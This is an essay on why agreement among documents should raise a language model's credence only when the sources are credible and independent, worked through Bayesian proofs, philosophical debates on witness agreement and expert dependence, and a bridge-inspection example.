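# Why the internal coherence of a document set should not raise a model's confidence that it is true

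## Coherence, evidence and what a language model reads

Philosophers have long asked how far agreement among reports is evidence that they are true. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that it is right. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks their memory by picturing a page of the timetable. He objects that the picture cannot confirm the memory unless the picture can be tested too, because "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

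If a line in the first copy of the newspaper is smudged, a second copy will show what the editors printed. But it doesn't help the buyer find out whether the story is true, because it came off the same press and would be identical either way.

A version of this problem now arises with large language models, programs that answer questions in prose after training on huge amounts of text. People give these models sets of documents and ask what happened. The documents may agree, cite one another and fill in each other's missing details. How much should this raise a model's confidence that the documents are true?

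### Coherence, consistency and the probability axioms

Coherence is how well the claims in a set agree with and support one another, judged from their contents alone. It requires more than logical consistency, which means only that the claims could all be true together. "Copper conducts electricity" and "the library closes at six" are consistent, but neither gives any reason to believe the other.

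The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example of claims that fit together: John was at the scene of a robbery, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum in his bank the next day. In 1934 the philosopher A. C. Ewing required each member of a coherent set to follow logically from the others. The claims about John fail that standard, as would nearly everything people actually believe. C. I. Lewis loosened the requirement in 1946, defining a set as coherent if each member becomes more probable on the assumption that the rest are true. The claims about John easily meet this definition. In 1985 Laurence BonJour made consistency a necessary condition and treated coherence beyond that as a matter of degree. On his account, coherence increases with the number and strength of the inferential links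 between claims, and it decreases when the set breaks into unconnected parts or contains anomalies that nothing else in it explains.

The words "from their contents alone" in the definition mean that coherence doesn't depend on who made the claims. Three strangers might each have supplied one of the claims about John, or a single enemy of his might have made up all three. The sentences and their coherence are the same in both cases, but most people would treat the two cases very differently.

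Statisticians use "coherent" in a different sense. They call a person's degrees of belief coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Someone who is 60% sure of rain tomorrow and also 60% sure of no rain breaks the axioms. That person would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, and would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models give for future political and economic events. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a single law, that the probability of an event must equal the weighted average of its probabilities across the possible cases. Seven leading models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they followed this law, and persistent violations were a sign that a model's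 answer was wrong.

That is useful to know about a model, but it does not settle how much a model should believe a set of agreeing documents. A model could obey every axiom and still become nearly certain of a claim because it appears in ten photocopies, if it started by assuming that each photocopy was an independent source. Ruling out that assumption requires facts about where the documents came from, which the axioms do not provide.

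### Credence and the likelihood ratio

A credence is a degree of belief in the form of a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule gives the way a credence ought to change when evidence arrives, and the rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

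P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H))

For example, a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 changes those odds to 2 to 4, which is a credence of one third. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 does not change the odds, however vivid or detailed it is.

When the evidence is a report, the likelihood ratio compares the chance that someone would have made the report if the claim were true with the chance that someone would have made it if the claim were false. Fluent writing and detail matter only so far as they would be harder to produce if the claim were false. The same rule applies to a whole file of reports taken together, but the ratio then also depends on how the reports came to be in the same file.

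Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out what the rule implies for a model that receives a proposed answer from a source. They use logarithms, so the evidence is added to the model's prior opinion instead of multiplying it. How far the model should shift depends on two facts about the source: how often it is right, and how likely it is to give this particular answer when it is wrong. The size of the shift does not depend on the model's prior opinion, because that opinion is already included in the sum.

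Actual models depart from Bayes' rule. In arithmetic tests on nine models, Kawada and Kellis found that the models gave their earlier opinion a weight between 0.20 and 0.65 in the final answer, where the rule requires 1, so they gave up too much of that opinion when shown a proposed answer. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found somewhat more hopeful results across five families of models, with the larger and more capable ones changing their credences in closer agreement with the rule. However, it measured the correlation between expected and observed changes, which can stay high even if every change is twice the proper size. Bayes' rule is therefore best used as a standard for judging what models do with documents, since it is a poor predictor of their behavior.

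### How documents reach a model

A document can influence a model's answer by three routes.

A language model first reads documents during training, when developers adjust its parameters on a vast collection of text. The model keeps what it learned from a document in those parameters, without keeping the document itself. When it later answers a question, it usually has no record of which documents it learned the answer from or how many of them were copies.

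In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), by contrast, a search step finds documents in a database or on the web and places them in the model's context, and the model uses them to answer. The context is all the text a model receives for one answer: instructions, user messages, retrieved documents and the results of any tools it has used. Because the documents are in the context, the model can at least compare them.

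The third route is conversation. A user pastes in a file or describes a situation over many messages, and each message becomes part of the context for the next answer. The outputs of other AI systems can arrive the same way.

Copying affects all these routes. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, point out that dozens of newspapers may reprint one news agency story, so a model meets the same claim many times although only one reporter looked into it. They call reports "independent" only if their authors gathered their information separately. A copy may be a verbatim reprint, an edited version or a complete rewording, so different wording does not prove a different source.

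### Why the context alone is often not enough

A human investigator can check a file of documents by telephoning the office named on the letterhead or inspecting the thing in dispute. A model that answers from its context alone can do neither. It has only text, and the evidence of where that text came from is usually more text.

Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance, or record of where a message came from. Claimed provenance is a statement in the text itself, such as a line naming a government inspector as the author. Role-based provenance is the message's position in the conversation, such as the slot for tool results or the slot for the user. Authenticated provenance rests on a check outside the text. They argue that the first two are limited because, if the same text could have come from either of two origins, no rule based only on the text can tell which one it came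 from. Anyone able to write that text therefore gets any extra trust the model gives to the more trusted origin. A cryptographic tag avoids this problem because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one, and a separate program can verify it.

Software that detects similar texts is of limited help. Metales and colleagues distinguish how similar two texts are, whether one derives from the other, whether their sources gathered information separately, and whether the claim is true. They use their detectors to measure the first and estimate the second, but make no claims about the other two.

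Models bring some knowledge of their own to judging sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting sources, borrows two terms from research on human readers. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a type of source, such as a newspaper or a social media account, and reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about a source. A model can learn a good deal about both in training. But this knowledge concerns the real newspaper, and the context may contain only a page with the newspaper's name at the top.

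Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should judge shared documents, search results and tool outputs by their reliability. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool and should be more sceptical of a low-quality website. The document also acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what users and the businesses that deploy it say about themselves. This guidance is sensible, but it does not explain how the model should judge a file's reliability when the only evidence is the file itself.

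### What agreement can and cannot establish

The answer has three parts. Coherence by itself is not evidence of truth. Agreement between credible, independent sources is. Incoherence can still reveal error.

Coherence by itself, without any knowledge of how the documents came to exist, is not enough to justify believing them. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out two old objections to coherence theories of justification that explain why. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among the members of a set, so nothing in it ties the set to the world outside. The alternative systems objection is that for every coherent set there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. Such alternatives are easy to produce with documents. Anyone who can write ten consistent documents in which a bridge fails an inspection can write ten more in which it passes,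 with the same inspector on the same morning. A reader who relied on coherence alone would believe whichever ten they received.

Most coherence theorists take this point seriously and give special standing to some beliefs close to experience. Many then hold that coherence can strengthen the credibility beliefs already have, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can create credibility where there was none.

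A source is credible here if its report, taken alone, makes the claim more probable. Sources are independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, learning that one source has reported it doesn't change the probability that another will. When sources are both credible and independent, their agreement can be very strong evidence, as Lewis argued with the example of unreliable witnesses who separately tell the same story. People therefore have some reason to trust coherent accounts, since real events tend to leave traces in several places, with several people who had no reason to consult each other, and those traces usually fit together. Because coherence and separate traces occur together in ordinary life, it is easy to attribute to coherence the support that the separate traces provided.

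Incoherence is different because it shows that there is an error, whatever the sources. If one document says the inspection took place in March and another says that no inspection took place that year, a reader can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing who wrote either, though the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

### Ten documents about a bridge

For example, a model's context might contain ten documents that fit together well and all claim that a particular bridge failed a safety inspection. Before reading them, a reasonable judge gives that claim a probability of 0.05, perhaps because about one in twenty inspections ends in failure.

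Suppose also that a source asked about the bridge will report a failure with probability 0.6 if the bridge failed and 0.2 if it did not. One such report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The source is useful but not very good, since it misses four in ten real failures and raises a false alarm for one in five sound bridges.

These figures describe one source answering one question, so they don't show whether the ten documents are ten such answers, one answer and nine copies of it, or the work of someone who knew nothing about the bridge. Anyone judging the file has to find that out, starting with whether the sources are any guide to the truth, because having many separate sources doesn't help if none of them is.

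1. Does each document count as evidence when taken alone? Its source must have been more likely to make the claim if the bridge failed than if it passed.
2. How many origins do the ten documents have? An origin is a person or process that gathered information for itself, so ten reprints of one story have one.
3. Given the answers so far, does the way the contents fit together make the whole account more probable, or only more satisfying to read?
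4. Could a single author have wanted the documents to agree, and have written or selected them for that purpose?
5. Which of these answers rest on something outside the file? A letterhead, a cross-reference or a note that two inspectors never met is one more claim in the same ten documents.

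## Checking whether each document counts as evidence by itself

The first check is whether each document has individual credibility, meaning that it makes its claim more probable when taken alone. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour disagreed about whether reports need this property before their agreement can count as evidence. Probability theory settles most of their dispute and also explains why a set of documents can look convincing when none of them is evidence by itself.

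### Lewis and BonJour on unreliable witnesses

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), Lewis imagines several unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having conferred. Any one of their reports may do little to confirm the story. But witnesses who aren't telling the truth could tell so many different stories that several of them would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Their agreement therefore makes the story probable, but only if each report has some credibility of its own, however slight. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) quotes Lewis's reason for denying that a made-up story gains any support from its coherence. If it did, unreliable witnesses would serve the truth whenever they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement".

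BonJour accepted the example in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) but rejected the condition. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will make truth-telling "the only available explanation", whatever anyone thought of them beforehand, and even if they are habitual liars. The point mattered to him because he was then defending coherentism, which he later gave up. Coherentism is the view that beliefs get their justification only from the way they support one another, so it fails if some beliefs must bring credibility of their own.

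### The proof

In 1997, Michael Huemer published a proof against BonJour that covers two witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson generalized it in 2002. Let A be the claim that the bridge failed, and let E1 and E2 be two reports that it failed. All probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The proof needs two assumptions.

Conditional independence:

P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A)
P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A)

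This is the earlier definition of independent sources, written in symbols. It allows the reports to be correlated. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, gives the example of a boy who tells his father that there is a leak in the bathroom. The father now has more reason to expect the same news from his daughter, because there is probably a leak and she can see it too. The children's reports are connected only through the leak, so they are conditionally independent.

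No individual credibility:

P(A | E1) = P(A)
P(A | E2) = P(A)

Each report alone leaves the probability of a failure where it was. The derivation then runs as follows.

1. By Bayes' rule, P(A | E1) = P(E1 | A) × P(A) / P(E1). The left side equals P(A), so P(E1 | A) = P(E1).
2. P(E1) is a weighted average of P(E1 | A) and P(E1 | not-A). An average of two numbers can equal one of them only if the two are the same, so P(E1 | A) = P(E1 | not-A). Call this number k1.
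3. The same reasoning gives P(E2 | A) = P(E2 | not-A). Call this number k2.
4. By conditional independence, P(E1, E2 | A) = P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A) = k1 × k2.
5. For the same reason, P(E1, E2 | not-A) = k1 × k2.
6. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is therefore 1, and P(A | E1, E2) = P(A).

Each report after the second also multiplies both sides by the same number, provided it is conditionally independent of all the earlier reports taken together.

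Suppose each of the ten sources in the bridge example would report a failure with probability 0.4 whether or not the bridge failed. The chance that all ten do so is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. Such agreement is surprising, as BonJour said, but it is equally surprising whether the bridge failed or passed, so the credence stays at 0.05. A surprising fact favors an explanation only if the fact is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives. Truth-telling can't explain these reports, because the sources paid no attention to the bridge.

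Most files contain documents that fit together without repeating each other, such as an inspection log, an invoice for steel and a letter about a closed lane. Olsson's version covers this case. In his example, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Suppose each report is equally probable whether its own claim is true or false, and doesn't depend on anything else. Then the two reports are equally probable under all four combinations of true and false claims, so they don't change the joint probability of the claims. The link between guns and professional crime was already included in that probability before anyone testified.

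### What agreement adds when each report has some credibility

If each report has a likelihood ratio above 1 and the reports are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply, so two reports support the claim more than either does alone. For the source described earlier, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. One report raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a credence of 3/22, or 0.136. Each further independent report from such a source triples the odds again.

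| Agreeing reports | Ratio 1 each | Ratio 1.2 each | Ratio 3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.587 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.116 | 0.927 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.246 | 0.9997 |

So Lewis was right that mediocre witnesses can make a story almost certain and that worthless ones cannot. Van Cleve (2011), in *Can coherence generate warrant ex nihilo?*, also concludes that coherence can increase existing credibility but cannot create it. Olsson points out that agreement would also add nothing if each report already made its claim certain.

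The figures for ten reports depend heavily on the assumption that the reports are independent. If nine of them are copies of the tenth, the first row of the table applies.

### What BonJour may have meant

Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, argues that the proof targets a view BonJour never held. On Roche's reading, BonJour called a witness credible if the claim is more likely true than false given the witness's report. If the claim's probability given the report is exactly 0.5, the witness has no credibility, and if it is below 0.5, the witness has "negative" credibility. In the proof, by contrast, a report has no credibility if it does not change the claim's probability.

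These standards differ greatly for the bridge. A report needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to raise the probability of a failure from 0.05 to 0.5, so a witness with no credibility in the sense Roche attributes to BonJour would be a very good source. The source with a ratio of 3 raises the probability only to 0.136 and would have negative credibility in that sense, yet five such sources raise it above 0.9. *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism* draws a similar distinction between how probable a proposition is and how strongly it confirms something else.

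Roche's main example has ten suspects, including Smith, who are equally likely to be guilty. Each witness is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a liar who always names an innocent suspect. Testimony from such a witness is still evidence. If Smith is guilty, the witness names Smith with probability 1/2. If Smith is innocent, the witness names Smith with probability 1/18, because the witness must be a liar and must pick Smith from the nine innocent suspects. The first probability is nine times the second, so one witness naming Smith raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second independent witness naming Smith raises it to 0.9.

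In this example, a witness whose word changes nothing must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. If such witnesses are lying, their agreement is still a striking coincidence. But as more of them testify, the chance that they are all truthful falls just as quickly as the chance of that coincidence, as Tomoji Shogenji replies in a passage quoted in Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. Much of the appeal of BonJour's position probably comes from mistaking a witness about whom we know nothing for one whose word is worth nothing.

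Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, gives a formula of Huemer's that shows where the threshold lies. Two independent witnesses choose among n equally likely answers, and each is right with probability p. A witness who is wrong picks one of the wrong answers at random. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

(np² − p²) / (np² − 2p + 1)

If there are ten possible answers and each witness is right with a probability p of only 0.3, an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.62. With a hundred possible answers, that probability rises to 0.95 (the chapter prints 0.86, an arithmetic error). If the witnesses do no better than blind guessing, so that p is 1/n for n possible answers, their agreement does not raise the probability above 1/n.

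Lewis wrote in one place as though coherence can help a memory only if the memory is already more probable than its denial. BonJour was right that this is too strict, but Lewis's basic condition, that the reports must do better than chance, still holds. A document can therefore be more likely wrong than right and still have some value as evidence.

### Huemer's second thoughts

Huemer changed his mind about what his own proof had established. In a 2006 review, *Against Coherence*, he still described Olsson's probabilistic case as a powerful challenge to coherence theories. In *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (2007), he argued that coherentists could reject the assumptions behind that case, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he withdrew the refutation without disputing the algebra.

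He first challenged the requirement of conditional independence. Its purpose was to exclude witnesses who simply repeat each other, and he thought a weaker requirement would do that. Under the weaker requirement, once the first witness has asserted the claim, the second must be more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false.

P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not-A)

Two reports can still be informative together even if neither is informative alone. Suppose one clerk tosses a coin and files a failure report if it lands heads. A second clerk inspects the bridge, then does the same as the first clerk if the bridge failed and the opposite if it passed. Each clerk files a failure report half the time whatever the state of the bridge, so neither report alone is evidence about the bridge. But if both clerks file one, the bridge certainly failed.

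Oddly, the bridge in this example also certainly failed if neither clerk files a report. Huemer proved that whenever two reports are individually worthless but jointly support a claim, the absence of both must also support it. The clerks are also not independent in any ordinary sense, since one of them read the other's work. The information came from the second clerk's visit to the bridge, and only someone who knows the arrangement can recover it from the two files. The clerks do meet Lewis's own definition of independence, which Olsson criticizes as too weak. It requires only that one report not make the other more likely if the claim is false. Lewis's conclusion therefore needs a stronger definition.

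To avoid the unwelcome result about silence, Huemer also redefined a report without credibility. On the new definition, a report has none if it leaves the claim unchanged when the other witness does *not* agree:

P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A | E2, not-E1) = P(A)

Agreement can add support under these conditions, but the conditions also give each report credibility in the original sense. The probability of a failure given the first report is an average over what the second witness might do. Suppose the second witness agrees one time in five, which would raise the probability to 0.5, and otherwise the probability stays at its starting value of 0.05. The first report alone then gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, almost three times the starting probability, so Lewis's condition holds. Huemer still does not find coherentism plausible.

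Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, found a different gap in the impossibility results, which do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Two reports of a failed inspection might both mention that the inspector's van had a flat tire. Both writers could have seen the tire, so their reports may remain connected even once we know whether the bridge failed. This limits the simple proof, and investigators are right to take an interest in odd details. But the reports must then have some connection with the van, the tire or another part of what happened. If each report is just as likely whatever happened to any of these things, and the reports are independent given all of these facts, the proof applies again to the whole story.

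### Explanatory coherence

Some coherentists reply that the fault lies with probability theory. The philosopher Paul Thagard measures coherence by how well claims explain one another. A hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains and conflicts with rival hypotheses. Thagard's computer model ECHO uses a neural network to decide which claims to accept and which to reject, respecting as many of these relations as possible. His theory gives observations some acceptability of their own, so even it does not rely on coherence alone.

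In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, Poston (2021) applied this method to witnesses, scoring one point for each link or conflict that a division respects. With one report, "the witness is reliable and right" and "the witness is unreliable and wrong" tie at 2, which fits BonJour's idea that a lone report provides no evidence. With two agreeing reports, Poston added the evidence that they agree and that nobody has observed any contact between the witnesses. The account on which both witnesses are truthful and independent then scores highest, at 12.

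The margin is narrow, though. By the same count, the account in which both witnesses are wrong and colluding scores 11. It explains each report and their agreement just as well, and it loses only because independence also explains why nobody saw the witnesses together. Without that observation, the two accounts tie. So in this model, agreement alone doesn't establish that the reports are true. That also takes an observation of the witnesses' contacts, and a file of documents can contain only claims about those contacts.

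Poston also considered two witnesses, Tim and Tam, who each toss a coin to decide what to report. He agrees that their matching reports give no reason to believe anything, as the proof requires. He concludes that the proof treats the value of a witness's report as fixed, when agreement might change our view of it. His other paper defends this idea with a story about his house. One night he saw a strange shadow in his son's room and dismissed it. A day later the two-year-old said something like "snake", and Poston took it for play. When his six-year-old daughter said it was a snake a few days later, he connected the three events, searched the room and found a snake.

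The earlier signs were probably worth something. A toddler is presumably a little more likely to say "snake" when there is one in the room, and a parent can sensibly ignore evidence that weak until more arrives. A model that Poston takes from Olsson shows how quickly such evidence can add up. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the sources on the bridge are perfectly reliable, and that otherwise each reports a failure at random with probability 0.05. One report raises the credence in a failure only from 0.05 to about 0.06, which anyone might overlook. Two reports raise it to 0.21, and three to 0.81. If the chance of reliability is zero, no number of reports will raise the credence.

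Poston accepts this result, so his argument requires a reader who starts out certain that the sources are unreliable and gives up that certainty when they agree. Bayes' rule does not allow this, so he borrows a different rule for revising beliefs. He compares the change to assuming that a coin is fair and then dropping the assumption after seeing 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. People do revise assumptions this way, and they should. But a reader who drops an assumption because of evidence can also be described as having been 99% sure of it, in which case each toss was weak evidence by itself. And a reader with good reason to be certain that some documents are worthless, for instance because they came from a random text generator, should not give up that certainty because the documents happen to match.

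### Where a document's credibility comes from

A reader who knows nothing about a source should assume neither that its reports are worthless as evidence nor that they support what they say. Roche's even-chance witness was worth listening to because the liars picked among nine names at random. If every liar had a grudge against Smith, an accusation against Smith would be much weaker evidence. And if a source mostly reported failures for sound bridges, its report of a failure would be evidence that the bridge was sound.

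Van Cleve adds that the argument from agreement assumes the witnesses really testified, a requirement that matters a great deal for documents. If the courtroom might be part of a dream or a novel, the coherence of the testimony counts for little. Catherine Elgin, whose coherentism van Cleve criticizes, replies that coherence is enough if we begin with things a person already believes. Elgin grants that the difference between the two positions depends on where one starts. A model doesn't yet believe a document that has just appeared in its context, so Elgin's starting point isn't available.

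The model has a text with an inspector's name on it. Suppose there is an even chance that the text came from the inspector's office, whose reports have a likelihood ratio of 3, and an even chance that it came from someone who would have written "failed" whatever the state of the bridge. The text then has probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 if the bridge failed, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if it did not. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.33, and the model's credence that the bridge failed rises only from 0.05 to 0.066.

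The model should therefore check what outside the document connects it to the bridge. This might be a signature that a separate program has verified, a record of how often the office's past reports were right, or a copy retrieved directly from the office's register. Each of these can change the estimate of how likely the text is to have come from someone who examined the bridge, or of how accurate that person is.

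## Finding out how many independent origins the documents have

Ten agreeing reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, justify a credence of 0.9997 in a failure only if they are conditionally independent. The reader therefore has to find out how many origins the documents have, and whether separate origins could all be wrong for the same reason.

### How documents come to depend on one another

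Verbatim copying is the easiest kind of dependence to notice, because nine websites that paste in one inspector's report on a bridge also copy its spelling mistakes. Rewording the report removes those traces, but all nine websites still rely on one person's inspection.

Documents can also share an informant. Ten reporters might telephone the same engineer and each write a story without seeing the others' work. Their agreement establishes that the engineer said the bridge had failed, but it is no stronger evidence of the failure than the engineer's own statement. If that statement has a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader who is certain the engineer made it should have a credence of 0.136 that the bridge failed.

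A shared method is harder to detect, because the people using it may each have gathered information for themselves. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They may have discovered the method separately and never met. Yet once one of them has called a chicken male, the others are certain to agree, so a million verdicts justify the same 90% confidence as one. Similarly, ten inspectors who trust the same badly designed sensor are ten separate origins, but a fault in the design could mislead them all.

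Shared interests can have a similar effect. The philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Two favorable company studies could come from different laboratories and patients and still be biased in the same direction.

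People with their own information may also coordinate before they report. Two inspectors who compare notes might reach a better verdict than either would alone, but their two reports then record one shared verdict. Witnesses who coordinate to deceive may know nothing about the bridge.

In each of these cases, one report changes the probability of another even when the state of the bridge is known. If the bridge passed and an inspector wrongly reported a failure, anyone who copies that inspector will also report a failure.

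### Goldman on followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and objects to simply counting the other experts on each side. He gives the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because their beliefs are the same, but a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to accept a claim than the guru alone does.

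The proof splits the likelihood ratio of two reports into two factors. With E1 for the guru's report, E2 for the follower's and A for the claim:

P(E1, E2 | A) / P(E1, E2 | not-A) = [P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not-A)] × [P(E2 | E1, A) / P(E2 | E1, not-A)]

The first factor is the strength of the guru's report as evidence on its own. The second is the strength of the evidence the follower adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the second factor is 1/1 and the follower adds no evidence.

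A follower who repeats only 80% of the guru's claims, or 40%, also adds no evidence if that percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

The second report adds support only if its factor is above 1. Huemer later proposed this inequality in place of full conditional independence. Goldman describes two ways of meeting it. The second person may reach the conclusion without relying on the first at all, as a separate eyewitness or experimenter does. Or the second person may start from the first person's reasons, look for objections, and agree only after answering them. Either way, the second person had some chance of avoiding any mistake the first person made.

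John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to another's until we have evidence of a connection, which would allow us to just count experts. Goldman disagreed because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group. The same seems true of documents. Two articles on the same bridge have probably drawn on some of the same material, so a reader needs a reason to assume they are independent.

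Goldman accepts that laypeople may often presume some independence among scientists, who habitually criticize each other. But he denies that the larger side must be better supported. A small group of reliable people who reached their views separately can outweigh a large group that follows a few leaders. He says, for example, that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

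### Repeaters who use some judgment

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is false as a general rule and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explains that the assumption concerns the value of the first expert's word, which Goldman holds fixed. Coady's example is a weather forecaster whom several sensible people believe without question. They know nothing about weather, but they know the forecaster's record, so they may be good judges of forecasters. If they are, their trust is evidence that the forecaster deserves it. Coady calls this ability to recognize experts meta-expertise.

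The bridge example shows how much such trust can add. Suppose the original inspector is equally likely to be good or useless. A good inspector reports a failure with probability 0.9 if the bridge failed and 0.1 if it passed. A useless one does so with probability 0.3 either way. On average this gives 0.6 and 0.2, so the report has the familiar ratio of 3. Now an editor who never visits the bridge, but has some idea which inspectors are good, decides whether to repeat the report. The editor repeats good inspectors with probability 0.9 and useless ones with probability 0.3. The chance of getting both documents is then

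if the bridge failed: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45
if it passed: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The ratio rises from 3 to 5, and the credence from 0.136 to 0.208. So Coady is right that someone who only repeats a report can add support, but Goldman's inequality already allows for this. True reports come more often from good inspectors, so this editor is more likely to repeat a report if it is true. The editor therefore isn't a non-discriminating reflector, even though every word in the second document came from the first.

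However many such editors vouch for the inspector, they can at most make it certain that the inspector is good. A good inspector's report has a ratio of 9, which gives a credence of 0.32, the same as two independent reports from ordinary sources. Three such reports would give a credence of 0.587, which is higher than any amount of vouching for one inspector can justify.

Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady and rejects the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds no support, in work from 2013 that Barnett and Alves and Posselt discuss at length. She distinguishes two ways of depending on a source. An autonomous believer assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what they already know. Their agreement adds support even if the source's word is their only ground for the belief. A non-autonomous believer accepts whatever the source says,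 as a small child accepts what its parents say. Their agreement adds no support, but Lackey thinks this is because the believer is irrational. She therefore sees no need for a separate rule about dependence among experts who are equally rational.

Barnett's chicken example is an answer to this. Everyone in it is rational and has good evidence for the method, yet the additional verdicts are worthless, so irrationality can't be the explanation. He proposes that one opinion depends completely on another if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the other. This fits many of Lackey's cases. Suppose Chad copies Beth's exam answer but has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake in it. Nobody can be sure beforehand that their answers will match, so a match is some evidence that the answer is right. If Chad rereads every answer he copies but never changes one, his checking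 adds no evidence.

In the bridge example, a follower like Chad repeats every true report of a failure but only half of the false ones. That doubles the ratio from 3 to 6 and gives a credence of 0.24. A less careful follower who catches one false report in ten raises the ratio only to 3.33. A second careful follower would double the ratio again if they looked for different mistakes, but would add nothing if they always caught the same ones as the first.

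A better test than predictability is whether a repeater would have been less likely to repeat the claim if it had been false. Barnett's own examples show where predictability fails. If Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer on a six and copies her answer otherwise, nobody can be certain what he will write. His answer still adds no evidence for anyone who has seen Beth's, because the die has nothing to do with the problem. Goldman's inequality already covers this case, since Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

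Coady applies the same reasoning to rumors. He argues that a rumor usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend to pass it on if they find it plausible and drop it if they don't. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, objects that people often find a claim plausible because it fits other false beliefs they share. Medieval Europeans spread stories of Jews murdering Christian children for that reason, and the spread of those stories was no evidence that they were true. Alexandra accepts that workplace rumors tend to be accurate and to improve with retelling, as research since the 1940s has found. Retelling filters out falsehoods only where people can recognize them, and in a workplace several people usually know something relevant, everyone has a stake in getting it right, and a colleague who spreads nonsense gets a reputation for it.

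### Why a small doubt about independence matters so much

A reader seldom knows whether ten documents are independent. Let d be the probability, before anyone reads them, that all ten repeat one original report, and assume that otherwise they are fully independent. Let E be the event that all ten report a failure.

If the bridge failed, E can come about in two ways. The documents may all repeat one report, which announces a failure with probability 0.6. Or they may be independent, in which case all ten sources must report the failure separately. The same two possibilities exist if the bridge passed, with 0.2 in place of 0.6:

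P(E | A) = d × 0.6 + (1 − d) × 0.6^10
P(E | not-A) = d × 0.2 + (1 − d) × 0.2^10

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio L. The odds before reading were 1 to 19, so the credence afterwards is L / (L + 19). When d is 0.001, the two probabilities are 0.00664 and 0.000200. L is therefore about 33.2, and the credence is 33.2 / 52.2, or 0.64.

| d, the chance of a single original | Likelihood ratio of the ten reports | Credence that the bridge failed | Chance of a single original, after reading |
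|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 304 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.136 | 1 |

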